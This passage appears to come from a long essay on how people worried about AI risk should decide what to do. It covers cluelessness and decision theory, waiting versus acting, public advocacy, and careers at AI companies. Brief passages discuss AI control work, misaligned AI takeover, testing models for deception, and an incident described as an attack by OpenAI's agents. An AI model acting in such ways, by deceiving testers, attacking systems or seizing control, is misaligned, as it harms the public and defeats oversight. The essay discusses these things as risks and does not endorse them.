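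Even a tiny change in extinction risk could matter more than the life saved. Mogensen cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that lowering extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. At that rate, a change of one in 10<sup>16</sup> is worth one life. If the evidence can't rule out that bed nets raise the risk by slightly more than this, then Make-A-Wish is the better donation under some reasonable probabilities, and the maximality rule permits either donation.

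Mogensen doubts that giving to projects aimed directly at the long-run future solves the problem, because nobody has, or will soon have, good evidence that such projects achieve their ultimate aims. He admits that he can't prove reasonable probabilities must be so spread out, and relies partly on intuition. He is inclined to think that the usual priorities of effective altruists are correct, but says he doesn't know how to defend them without understating the uncertainty.

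The maximality rule has an odd consequence of its own. Suppose bet A pays $15 if alignment is easy and loses $10 if it is hard, while bet B pays $15 if alignment is hard and loses $10 if it is easy. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But if the chance that alignment is hard could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, each bet's expected value ranges from −$5 to +$10, so the rule permits someone who considers the bets separately to decline both. Donors who judge projects one at a time could make the same mistake, rejecting two projects that would clearly do good together because their risks offset each other.

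### Outcomes nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, thinks the problem is deeper than missing probabilities. People have never thought of some possible outcomes and can describe others only vaguely, a condition he calls unawareness. For example, "misaligned AI takes over" covers many futures of very different value.

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets out an argument with three premises:

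1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, a person needs reason to think that an ideal reasoner with the same evidence would give it a higher expected value.
2. If the person's understanding of the consequences is too coarse, they have no basis for thinking this.
3. People's understanding of the total consequences of their actions is that coarse.

It follows that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any action to any other. DiGiovanni thinks people can trust their judgement when they both understand the relevant mechanisms well and have consistently succeeded in similar situations. Work on AI risk meets neither condition. Nobody has seen a superintelligence or watched a civilisation spread through space, and effective altruists have repeatedly found reasons to think that a project that seemed good might be harmful.

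One of DiGiovanni's examples is work on AI control, or methods of preventing AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned. Such methods might make companies complacent, speed up AI development, or attract people who would otherwise have done something better. To see how much these side effects matter, he divides the future into four possibilities and makes rough guesses about each. The two columns of values below differ in only one number.

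| Future | Effect of the work on its probability | Value, first guess | Value, second guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI controls it | −2 percentage points | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent people control it | +1 point | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent people control it | +0.1 points | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.9 points | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value of the work | | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |

The arithmetic is correct, but on the second guess a future run by misaligned AI is three and a half times as good as one run by benevolent people. Most people who work on AI risk would reject that. If a takeover is worse than each of the other three futures, the work in this table must do good, because it makes all three more likely and a takeover less likely. Even with that ranking, other work that made a takeover slightly less likely could do harm if it also made malevolent people much more likely to gain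 control instead of benevolent ones. DiGiovanni also gives another set of guesses, in which control work raises the chance of a takeover by half a percentage point.

### Best guesses

The most common reply is that people have to choose anyway, so they should make the best guess they can. DiGiovanni answers that being forced to choose doesn't give anyone a reason to choose one option over another. If the evidence allows any probability from 0.4 to 0.7, someone who settles on 0.55 has picked that figure without a reason.

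People debated this point, among others, when Tremlett and Aldred (2026), in *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, offered up to $50,000 for a solution or a decisive objection to DiGiovanni's argument. One commenter said that every belief ultimately rests on something that has no further justification, so arbitrariness can't be a special objection to precise probabilities. The commenter added that precise estimates have a good record in short-term decisions, and that the short term and the long term don't differ in principle.

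The practical difference, at least, is large, because short-term forecasters find out when they are wrong. But DiGiovanni's objection doesn't make following a best guess irrational. As long as the guess lies within the reasonable range, the option that is best on that guess can't be worse than an alternative on every probability in the range. The maximality rule therefore always permits people to choose that option, though it doesn't require them to.

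The rule leaves people with too many permissible options rather than none, so "paralysis" is a poor name for the result. This may not matter to someone who already enjoys working on AI, but it matters more to someone deciding whether to give up half their income, because being allowed to make a sacrifice is a weak reason to make it. Greaves notes that many people sympathetic to effective altruism give little or nothing because they lack confidence that their donations do good.

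Another version of the reply is that unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad, so their expected value is zero. This works in the example of the old lady. DiGiovanni objects that once people discover a new risk from their project, they have some evidence about what else they may have missed, and no longer have a reason to assume that the unknown effects cancel out exactly. A commenter responded that people should adjust their estimate in the direction of the evidence. DiGiovanni answered that the evidence points in several directions at once, so the overall adjustment is unclear.

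### How wide is the range?

Greaves and MacAskill accept that probabilities may be imprecise, but deny that they are imprecise enough to matter here. In a 2021 defence of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future should be a main priority, they write that no reasonable probability implies that efforts to reduce AI risk save only 0.001 lives per $100, or one life per $100,000. If they are right, every reasonable estimate is higher than that, and therefore positive.

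DiGiovanni thinks Greaves and MacAskill greatly underestimate how often work on AI could backfire. The evidence supports him on particular projects, such as the OpenAI grant. Their claim is more plausible for projects that can help without making AI more powerful or endorsing a company. So it should be possible to accept their claim for some work on AI and reject it for the rest.

The title of Stefan Schubert's 2022 blog post, *Against cluelessness: pockets of predictability*, refers to a similar idea. Even if most long-run effects are unpredictable, a few may be predictable, and people can concentrate on those. Human extinction is the obvious candidate because it is permanent. If it happened, we could predict that there would still be no humans a million years later.

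DiGiovanni distinguishes between knowing that an outcome is bad and knowing that a project makes it less likely. It is easy to tell that deflecting an asteroid would make extinction less likely, because engineers understand the mechanism, but much harder to tell whether persuading a government to regulate AI would. He also questions whether extinction is bad from an impartial viewpoint, since humanity, if it survived, might create a civilisation full of suffering, or other beings might use the space better. This won't persuade someone who is more certain that extinction is bad than of any argument against that view. DiGiovanni replies that nobody can perceive the value of such complex consequences directly.

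A simple argument for thinking ahead is that people who have studied a danger usually cope better than people who meet it unprepared, and somebody will make the big decisions about AI whether or not anyone has studied them. Gregory Lewis, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that forecasters do better than chance on difficult geopolitical questions. He thinks similar judgement should do at least slightly better than chance in choosing between actions. If a right choice gains 1 and a wrong choice loses 1, being right 51% of the time gains an average of 0.02 per decision.

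This is a good reason to expect that preparation helps people achieve nearby aims, such as noticing that a model is deceiving its testers. It is weaker evidence that they can improve the total value of the future. DiGiovanni points out that nobody has a track record of doing that, and that the hypotheses people think of may be a biased sample, for example because people favour interesting ones. A consistent bias could make people right 49% of the time instead of 51%.

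### Setting aside what one cannot judge

Many people respond to complex cluelessness by ignoring the effects they can't judge and acting on the ones they can. Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and a fourth co-author try to turn this response into a decision theory in *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025).

Suppose a bed net is worth +1 to the child who sleeps under it, while its effect on everyone else could be anything from −1,000 to +1,000. The total could then be anything from −999 to +1,001, so the maximality rule doesn't settle whether to give the net. Bracketing excludes the effect on everyone else, so the total is +1 and there is a reason to give the net.

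Bracketing has two versions. In the bottom-up version, people consider each beneficiary separately, drop those for whom the effect is unclear, and decide by the rest. In the top-down version, they look for the largest groups for which the combined effect is clear and do what is best for those groups. People using the bottom-up version may fail to prefer an option that would turn out better whatever happens. Both versions can lead to circular rankings, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Someone with such preferences might keep paying to swap one option for the next until they were back where they started, though Kollin and colleagues describe a way to avoid this when applying bracketing to a series of choices.

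They conclude that bracketing favours near-term causes over attempts to improve the distant future. An AI project can still qualify if it clearly lowers the risk that an AI system kills people who are alive today, because one can judge the interests of those people. But bracketing removes the argument that the work is more important than anything else because trillions of people might live later.

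DiGiovanni himself has doubts about bracketing. The verdict depends on how people divide up the consequences, and he thinks the choice between dividing them by person, by place or in some other way may be arbitrary. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* defends dividing them by person, arguing that what happens to each person has moral importance of its own. This is a sensible reason for anyone who thinks benefits matter because of the people who receive them, but someone concerned only with total value could reject that moral assumption.

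DiGiovanni has since proposed setting aside the moral views that give no answer, rather than setting aside consequences, and letting the remaining views decide. For example, someone who considers only total consequences may be unable to say whether kicking a puppy is wrong, since an outraged onlooker might work harder on AI safety as a result, but almost every other moral view forbids it.

### The paralysis argument

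MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The paralysis argument*, present a different argument that leads to inaction. They use it to challenge the common belief that it is worse to harm people than to let them come to harm, and that reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons for benefiting them. This belief explains why most people think it wrong to run over one person on the way to rescuing five.

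Someone who drives to the shops slightly delays other drivers, and so changes which children are born. Some of those children will grow up to cause fatal car crashes, and others will prevent deaths. Suppose the trip causes 1,000 deaths and prevents 1,000. If each death caused counts twice as much as each death prevented, the trip scores −2,000 + 1,000, or −1,000. Someone who stays at home merely allows whatever deaths and rescues then occur, and these count equally, so staying at home scores 0. No ordinary benefit of shopping could make up the difference. The same is true of almost everything people do, so they should do as little as possible.

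This argument needs only simple cluelessness. Greaves could dismiss the unforeseeable effects of helping the old lady because harm and benefit were equally likely and equally weighty. If harm counts for more than benefit, equal chances of each no longer cancel out. MacAskill and Mogensen don't recommend inaction, because they regard that conclusion as absurd and therefore as evidence that something is wrong with ordinary moral beliefs.

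One objection is that nobody has reason to complain about the shopping trip in advance, because each person is as likely to benefit from it as to suffer. MacAskill and Mogensen reply with the example of an automated ambulance that runs over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save more patients. They think buying it would be wrong even if it improved everyone's chances of survival. But someone could reasonably object to the ambulance and accept the shopping trip, because the ambulance follows a policy of killing people to save others and the shopper has no such policy.

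MacAskill and Mogensen's preferred way out is to aim directly at the long-run future. Work to prevent extinction has an expected benefit large enough to weigh against the unforeseeable harms. But this would justify only that work, so a person would have to spend their whole life on it. They would also need to know that the work helps, and Mogensen doubts in *Maximal cluelessness* that they can. A person who accepted both papers' reasoning in full would have no clear way to avoid the conclusion that they should do nothing.

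### What advice remains, and whether inaction is safer

The views lead to quite different advice for somebody considering work on AI.

| View | Advice |
|---|---|
| People should use their best guess | Do whatever has the highest expected value, taking speculative long-run effects into account |
| Probabilities are ranges, and maximality is the right rule | Work on AI or don't, but reject any option that another beats on every reasonable estimate |
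| People should bracket effects they can't judge | Help those whose benefit is clear, which usually means near-term work |
| DiGiovanni's argument succeeds | Expect no guidance from impartial benevolence, and rely on other values such as honesty and compassion |
| The paralysis argument succeeds | Do as little as possible, or devote everything to the long-run future |

Some advice holds under most of these views. One example is to deal honestly, because honesty matters on nearly every moral view. Anyone who thinks an aim is worth pursuing also has reason to choose the better of two ways to pursue it, such as a test for deception that catches more faults than another and costs no more. DiGiovanni says some people would also advise saving resources until the situation is clearer, but he doubts that this avoids his argument, since nobody can foresee the effects of saving either.

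Only the paralysis argument favours inaction as such, and even that argument is shaky. MacAskill and Mogensen describe an earthquake that throws one person on top of another. If the person on top lies still, the one underneath suffocates, and this seems much more like killing than letting die. They admit they are not totally confident that their argument recommends stillness.

For everyone else, doing nothing also has unknown long-run effects. A donor who decides against an AI project will spend the money on something else, and a researcher who leaves a company changes who does the research. Inaction looks safer in the earlier example partly because it scores exactly 0. A very cautious person, who judged each option by its lowest expected value, would choose inaction over an action that might score −0.2. But a score of 0 means only that nothing changes, and the existing situation may be terrible.

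Suppose that without the action, the future is worth −5 if alignment is hard and +1 if it is easy, and that the action adds 0.4 in the hard case and subtracts 0.2 in the easy one. The lowest value is now −5 for doing nothing and −4.6 for acting, so the same cautious person should act. If the action instead subtracts 0.2 in the hard case and adds 0.4 in the easy one, the lowest value for acting is −5.2, and the cautious person should do nothing. Speeding up a trusted developer is probably an action of the second kind, since it would do most harm if alignment turned out to be hard. Research into detecting deception is more likely to be of the first kind.

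## What does vigilance ask of people, and when should it give way to action?

Karnofsky ended his 2021 series with a call to vigilance instead of a call to action, because he couldn't yet say which actions would help and hoped this would become clearer with time. He told readers who found his case convincing not to rush to "do something" and then move on. He advised them to take whatever robustly helpful actions they could already see, and otherwise to get into a better position to act later.

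He also tried to convey a mood. Karnofsky wrote that he felt "an odd mix of intensity, urgency, confusion and hesitance", and that he felt ignorant about what to do next. He compared people today to passengers on a plane that is speeding down a runway, who don't know why they are moving so fast or what is coming. He then made four requests:

1. Learn about AI, about science and technology in general, and about the relevant parts of policy and national security.
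2. Move your career towards these subjects when an opportunity comes up.
3. Meet other people who care about them. He believed such contacts had been one of the main reasons people ended up in high-impact work.
4. Take any robustly helpful opportunity you see.

Learning, changing jobs and meeting people all prepare someone to act without committing them to a policy. Karnofsky also offered readers a form for describing their skills and interests, because he often had to look for a particular kind of person to fill a job or give advice. In 2024 he added a link to a newer census by 80,000 Hours. Filling in a form takes minutes and may be very useful, but it leaves someone else to decide when to act.

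### When waiting pays

Suppose someone has to choose between two opposite actions, such as campaigning to speed up an AI company or to slow it down. The right choice is worth +1 and the wrong one −1. If they have a 55% chance of choosing correctly today, acting now has an expected value of 0.55 − 0.45, or 0.10. If a year of study would raise that chance to 75%, acting a year from now would be worth 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.50.

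The opportunity might disappear in the meantime. If the chance of that is *r*, waiting is worth 0.50 × (1 − *r*), which is more than 0.10 as long as *r* is below 80%. So this person should wait even if they think the opportunity will probably be gone in a year.

The threshold is sensitive to both estimates of the chance of choosing correctly.

| Chance of choosing correctly now | Chance after a year of study | Wait unless the chance of losing the opportunity exceeds |
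|---|---|---|
| 55% | 75% | 80% |
| 55% | 60% | 50% |
| 65% | 75% | 40% |
| 70% | 75% | 20% |

The 80% figure also depends on people being able to change sides. Suppose they could only support one campaign or do nothing, and after a year of study would judge the campaign correctly 75% of the time. They would support a good campaign with probability 0.55 × 0.75 and a bad one with probability 0.45 × 0.25. Waiting would therefore be worth the difference, 0.30, instead of 0.50, and the threshold would fall to about 67%. If they could change sides but a year's delay halved their effect, the threshold would be 60%.

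### Which numbers believers dispute

Most of the argument in late 2026 is about *r*, and it grew sharper in November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now expect AI that can replace a company's whole research staff to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and they give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

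Even at the top of that range, waiting can still be worth more than 0.10. If the opportunity lasts until AI can do all white-collar work, and *r* is 65%, waiting is worth 0.50 × 0.35, or 0.175. For someone who can't change sides, it is worth 0.105, so the two options are almost equal.

But many opportunities would close earlier. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, argues that if the leading company fails to solve alignment, there is a substantial chance that only a pause or drastic slowdown within 6 to 12 months could avert catastrophe. He thinks most non-technical people in AI safety are following plans that will produce results too late. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, points out that it takes time to campaign, move money and turn it into results, and thinks more funding would be useful within weeks rather than months. A campaign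 that needs nine months to build support may be too late if it waits a year to start.

Others think *r* is lower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks humanity could realistically pass a point of no return that year, but probably won't. He considers a plan bad if it assumes more time than this, or if it has no fallback in case the crucial events come later. The experts who gave a median date of 2050 for a demanding version of AGI would presumably put the chance of losing most opportunities within a year much lower still.

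The track record of recent forecasts supports a higher *r*. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, scored predictions against 18 months of AI progress. He found that he, experts and the public had all expected slower progress, and that forecasters with excellent records on geopolitics had underestimated it most. But outsiders can't check the evidence behind the latest jump in forecasts, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

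Believers also disagree about how much a year of study would teach them. In 2026 they learned a lot about when powerful AI might arrive, but that knowledge doesn't show whether supporting a particular company does good. Karnofsky's estimates for individual projects moved closer to 50% as he learned more. Supporters of a halt instead dispute the example's starting confidence of 55%. Someone who is already 75% sure which side to take gains nothing from a year of study that would only bring them to 75%.

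### Wiblin's projects for the public

Five years after Karnofsky asked readers not to rush, Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, listed seven projects for people who can't work on AI full time and told them to pick one and start this week. He writes that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but the issue isn't yet extremely important to them. He expects governments would respond if it were, because politicians fear being blamed for a disaster they had been warned about. He thinks the public as a whole could probably have more effect than the AI companies. Only a few thousand people know how to pursue superintelligence, and the machines they need are in enormous buildings at known locations, so the US government would have little difficulty stopping the race if it made that its top priority.

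The first item on the list is to tell friends, family and colleagues candidly about one's fears. Wiblin thinks people judge which views are sensible by listening to people they trust, and that a conversation might even lead someone else to take a full-time job in the field. He suggests explaining how one's thinking has changed and sending videos to people who are starting to worry.

Another project is to post one's views on social media repeatedly. According to Wiblin, somebody is paying for networks of fake accounts that make opposition to AI regulation look widespread, which may mislead journalists and policymakers. There are too few AI professionals to correct this impression, so ordinary people have to do it. He also asks people to write to, call and visit their elected representatives, who take personal contact very seriously when it clearly took effort.

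Some evidence suggests that politicians can be persuaded. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, Ishual (2026) describes a year of running the Canadian work of ControlAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk from AI. He has personally briefed more than 135 lawmakers since July 2025, and over 40 parliamentarians now publicly support the group's statement. That is impressive for one person, but he leads a campaign and briefs lawmakers for at least half an hour at a time, so his results are weaker evidence of what a constituent's letter can do.

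The evidence on public opinion is less encouraging. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, although campaigners were talking more about existential risk. This is compatible with Wiblin's majorities, since people can want AI to slow down because of their jobs or a planned data centre nearby. According to the post, some town meetings about data centres have had to move outdoors to fit everyone in. If those are the public's main concerns, a successful campaign could make AI a political priority without producing the policies Wiblin wants.

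Some projects on Wiblin's list depart from vigilance more than others. Talking candidly to friends is close to what Karnofsky recommended in 2023. Posting constantly on social media fits Karnofsky's advice less well, because short posts are likely to leave out the arguments against haste. The value of contacting a representative depends on what one asks for. Wiblin wants slower and more careful development, which some people who use the competition frame would consider harmful. If he is wrong, everyone who follows his advice will make the same mistake.

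Vigilance could still turn out to have been preparation for mobilising the public. On the forum LessWrong, robo (2024) complained in *robo's Shortform* that people worried about AI had no plan for when 40% of the public agreed with them. By November 2026 several groups had drafted laws or a treaty. In *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, ethanelasky (2026) wants an ambitious proposal to be ready for when a serious incident creates the political will to pass it. He also warns that the details matter, since some draft rules for licensed AI evaluators might exclude experienced organisations such as METR. People who have studied such details since 2021 are well placed to help now, and newcomers have to rely on their preparation.

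### Waiting for what?

Someone who has been vigilant for five years may have done the same things as someone who has only worried. In his essay, Karnofsky asked people to act "when the time comes", but he didn't name an event that would show it had come. The host of SuperDataScience's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* mentions a related warning from Todd's book on careers, that people can fail by over-preparing as well as by acting too early.

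One remedy is to set a trigger, an observable event, named in advance, that obliges a person or institution to change plans. For example, Jurkovic would lobby the US federal government if, within six months, there were an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face incident, an attack by OpenAI's agents. This trigger specifies a deadline and an action, but people could disagree about how to measure severity.

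Triggers can also be signals to stand down. Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, suggested that believers seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels much as it did in June 2025. He likened this to a stop-loss order, an investor's standing instruction to sell a share if its price falls to a certain level. He admitted that he couldn't define "basically like it does today" precisely. This is a serious weakness, because committed believers can always point to something that has changed. In this case they would have a good argument, since METR has now found a large acceleration inside an AI company.

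A dramatic incident may never come, or may come too late. Mowshowitz expects people to gradually lose the ability to change course, rather than lose it at one identifiable moment, so it makes sense to set a date as well as an event for reviewing one's plans. Someone in the earlier example could also decide to act once they put the chance of losing the opportunity in the coming year above a certain threshold. They would have to write the threshold down beforehand, because otherwise they could keep raising it.

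### Living with the belief

Years of alertness can also wear people out. *I won't be able to avert catastrophe* (nonplus, 2026) compares the writer's efforts to pushing a huge tanker with a stick from a boat. The post describes helplessness, anger, and grief for the world that the writer's future children may never experience. It also describes a panicked urge to "Do something", which is close to the impulse Karnofsky wanted readers to resist.

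In *Giving Up on Saving the World*, Worley (2026) recounts deciding in 2001, at 19, to devote his life to protecting the world from superintelligent AI, and giving up 25 years later. Valentine thinks the alarm may be misleading. A friend of his compared it to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever but actually repeats.

Todd agrees that the situation is frightening and considers pure excitement about AI "very off base". But he told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi in May 2026 that dwelling in fear isn't very helpful, and that people should move on to asking what they can do. He advises them to focus on what they can change and accept what they can't. He feels less stressed when he has worked out his part and is doing his best at it, and sometimes feels grateful to have any part in such an important event.

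Todd's advice is sensible for someone who has already found a useful task, but the promise of relief gives someone who hasn't a reason to settle on one too quickly, since doing something harmful can feel just as reassuring as doing something helpful. The advice also won't help much if someone believes, like nonplus, that nothing they do will make a difference.

Routine may help more than willpower. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Simple habbits to reduce AI risk*, recommends small, almost automatic actions, such as emailing representatives and keeping a list of research tasks ready for AI agents, so that nobody has to think of one when tired. Choosing triggers for action can also reduce the strain, because a person can then check them every few months and ignore most AI news in between. Someone who had checked the AI Futures Project's forecasts every three months in 2026 would have seen little change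 in August, when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines, but a dramatic change in November.

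## What does the belief imply for a career?

Karnofsky thinks most people can help far more through a full-time job than in any other way. In 2021 he could only ask readers to watch for chances to move towards AI and take them. Career advice for believers has since become more specific and urgent, mainly because there are now more jobs in which people can help and transformative AI seems closer.

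### From aptitudes to AI jobs

In *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, an 80,000 Hours interview from around the time of the series, Karnofsky said most people are wrong about where their career will be in ten years. He therefore advised them to build an aptitude, a broad skill that many employers can use, rather than aim for a particular job. Such aptitudes include running organisations, rising through a government, research, communication and information security.

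He imagined two project managers. One plans to work at an effective altruist organisation, while the other just wants to find out whether they are good at managing projects. Twenty years later, those organisations don't need project managers, but an AI company has a job nobody had foreseen that takes much the same skills. The manager who concentrated on the skill is ready for it, while the one with the plan has been disappointed. People can also find out quickly whether an aptitude suits them. After a year in government, for example, colleagues can tell a newcomer how they are doing, whatever those colleagues think about AI.

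Karnofsky also put great value on being ready to switch jobs. Someone with savings, friends in the field and a willingness to take a large pay cut could move as soon as their skills turned out to matter. He guessed that such a person, if successful and respected, has a higher expected impact than someone barely hanging on to a coveted job. The weakness of this advice is that people can follow it without changing much. One reader took it as permission to carry on almost as normal, and later thought that had been a bad plan.

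By 2023 Karnofsky was ready to recommend particular jobs. *Jobs that can help with the most important century* (2023) lists alignment research, government, politics, forecasting and information security. He thought information security might be as important as alignment research. AI companies struggled to hire good security staff, and newcomers could learn the work from the many specialists outside AI. He still thought it better to stay out of AI and build skills than to rush into a job that was a mediocre fit. A year later, he wrote in *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century* that well-developed organisations now had promising jobs for people who knew little about AI.

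80,000 Hours made a bigger change in March 2025. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but kept advising people about many others. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) announced that 80,000 Hours would put its new effort into AI and do little or no research on unrelated careers. The organization wanted to act before laws and norms were settled. It called the decision a bet and accepted that other causes would become more neglected.

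80,000 Hours (2025) originally called AGI by 2030 plausible. In early 2026 it changed this to "within the next decade", because it had come to think 2030 to 2035 more likely than any earlier date. By November, the AI Futures Project's forecasts had moved sharply earlier. A student who started a degree in early 2026 would have seen forecasts move later and then earlier before graduating.

80,000 Hours also said it would work out which signs would show that its strategy was failing, but didn't name any. A commenter asked for a public commitment to return to broader advice if, say, AI investment fell below a stated sum. Such a commitment would have been a trigger as described in the last section, and it would have helped readers who were making the same bet with their own careers.

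### Three timelines

Benjamin Todd planned around three scenarios in his May 2026 interview with Qureshi:

- **Short.** AI companies automate AI research within a couple of years, and AGI follows between about 2028 and 2030.
- **Medium.** Bottlenecks such as slower growth in computing power delay the automation of AI research until the early 2030s.
- **Long.** Current methods stop working well or become too expensive to scale up, and progress stalls, perhaps for several decades.

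Todd took the short scenario seriously because of what others had told him. Several forecasters with good records on AI thought there could be a 10% chance of automated AI research in 2026. Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028, and Todd had heard similar views at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People at AI companies see the technology first, but they also tend to have expected it to succeed.

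People have extra reason to work on the short scenario because the world would be least prepared for it, but a student may not have graduated before it arrives. Todd told 80,000 Hours that someone who spends ten years rising in government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. So he suggests that young people mostly plan for the medium scenario, and that established people can concentrate on the short one.

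He describes the best time to act as the point where a person's growing ability and the falling leverage of work on AI cross. Multiplying the two is more exact. If someone's ability grows by 30% a year while leverage falls by 20%, a year of their work will achieve 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04 times as much if they wait a year. Once their ability grows by only 20% a year, the figure is 0.96, and waiting makes their work less valuable. Even at 1.04, waiting may not be worthwhile, because they lose a year of work.

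### Training or acting now

Suppose a graduate can do 1 unit of good a year now, or 3 units a year after 4 years of training. The window for influencing AI closes after 4 years with probability *p*, and otherwise after 12. Acting now is worth 4 units if the window is short and 12 if it is long, or 12 − 8*p* on average. Training is worth nothing if the window is short and 3 × 8 = 24 units if it is long, or 24(1 − *p*) on average. Training is better if *p* is below 75%.

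The graduate may also have a middle option, such as one year of training that raises their output to 2 units a year. They would then produce 6 units in total if the window is short and 22 if it is long.

| Chance that the window closes after 4 years | Act now | Train for 1 year | Train for 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.2 | 20.4 | 21.6 |
| 25% | 10 | 18 | 18 |
| 50% | 8 | 14 | 12 |
| 75% | 6 | 10 | 6 |
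| 90% | 4.8 | 7.6 | 2.4 |

On these figures, a year of training beats acting untrained at every probability, and beats four years of training whenever *p* is above 25%.

A senior official who already does 3 units of good a year, and would not improve with training, should act now at any *p*. Taking four years out to train would mean 12 fewer units of good, whether the window is short or long.

The 75% threshold falls if work in the short scenario matters more. If each year of that work counts three times as much because so few people are prepared, four years of training is better than acting now only when *p* is below 50%. The threshold also falls to 50% if, instead, only half of those who train get the job they wanted and the others stay at 1 unit a year.

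Believers disagree about *p*. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of AGI by 2030 below 50%, which, on the original figures, favours training for four years over acting without training. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect much faster progress and might well put *p* above 75%.

### The jobs and the route into them

Todd thinks people wrongly assume that only technical researchers can help. When 80,000 Hours surveyed organisations it considers effective, many said they were short of people for operations, which includes management, accounting and hiring. Todd also sees a great need for people in communications, policy and government, and some need for lawyers, economists and historians. By September 2026, 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* listed nine AI career paths, including advocacy, computer hardware and work related to China.

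He says people have moved into such jobs within months, though not easily, and he recommends this route:

1. Take a crash course in the main risks, forecasts and organisations, for example through a reading list or a course from the training organisation BlueDot.
2. Choose a broad kind of work and some possible employers.
3. Talk to as many people in the field as possible, and ask what would put you in the best position to get a particular job in three months' time.
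4. Apply widely for jobs and for fellowships, which last from three months to two years.
5. If you have time, complete a project that you can show to employers, such as a piece of software or a series of blog posts.

Todd suggests that people who get no offers spend a year or two learning a useful skill in any field, or look for ways to help from their current job. This is close to what Karnofsky said about aptitudes in 2021.

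One of his examples is Jess Whittlestone, who studied philosophy at Oxford and then worked on evidence-based policy at the Behavioural Insights Team. She then moved into AI ethics and policy, and later led the AI policy team at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. She came to find AI policy very interesting, though she had no passion for it at first. Her path took several steps over several years, so it is better evidence for flexibility than for changing careers in three months.

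### How often do people succeed?

According to the Hoover Institution's biography of Todd, 80,000 Hours has helped more than 3,000 people find careers tackling the world's most pressing problems. That figure covers many causes besides AI, and it doesn't show how many people tried and failed, or what the 3,000 would have done without help.

Todd acknowledges that many AI jobs are very competitive, but he gives no figures. Figures would matter a lot to someone deciding whether to leave a job. If each application has an independent 3% chance of success, 30 applications give a 60% chance of at least one offer. At 1% each, the chance is only 26%. The real chance may be lower still, because an applicant who lacks experience is likely to be rejected by every employer.

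Even less is known about people who switch and regret it. Worley and Coxon have explained publicly why they stopped, but two accounts can't show how common this is, and people who return to their old profession rarely write about it. Fellowship programmes could produce much better evidence by taking applicants who narrowly won a place and those who narrowly missed one, and comparing the two groups a few years later.

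The survey of employers has a different limitation. Employers can report which posts they find hard to fill, but filling those posts helps the world only if the organisation's work is good for the world. This limitation matters most for the companies that build AI.

### Should believers work at frontier developers?

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* describes jobs at these companies as an important option whose impact is hard to assess. They are prestigious, well paid, and among the best ways to gain skills and standing in AI. But people in them may speed up dangerous technology, and 80,000 Hours advises against some roles altogether. A forum post of the same name presented a 2024 revision of this advice, which expressed more concern about the companies than the previous version.

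Karnofsky's 2023 list distinguished jobs in safety or security from other jobs. He thought it reasonable to believe that the other jobs do more harm than good, by helping a company push ahead before the world is prepared. Such a job might still be worthwhile at a company likely to be careful and successful. He generally advised against taking one mainly to influence the company's decisions.

Carlsmith makes perhaps the best case for joining, because he accepts so much of what opponents say. He puts the chance that this technology will destroy humanity's future at 10% or more, and thinks a wiser world wouldn't allow any company to build superintelligence yet. But he argues that a particular person's work can do good even at a company that does harm overall. He joined Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude, and the document that sets out how Claude should behave, which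 is hard to do from outside. He also thinks employees can help restrain AI, for example by developing good tests for danger, sharing evidence of it and supporting regulation.

Opponents reply that companies spend most of their resources on making AI more capable, and one more safety researcher is unlikely to change that. Salary, friendships and prestige may well shift the researcher's views towards the company's. Most people probably expect to influence their colleagues more than their colleagues influence them, so some of them must be wrong. If a researcher makes an important discovery, a confidentiality agreement may prevent them from sharing it. Opponents also doubt that people need these jobs for the training, since anyone good enough to get one could probably do useful work for a government institute or an independent group such as METR.

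Some people join, or stay, hoping to sound the alarm if something goes wrong. Coxon's resignation shows how difficult this is. Fortune (2026) criticised him for providing no emails, screenshots or specific examples of leaders ignoring warning signs, and for not proposing any legislation. He may have had legal reasons for saying so little. In that case, others who hope to warn the public should check before joining what they would be free to reveal.

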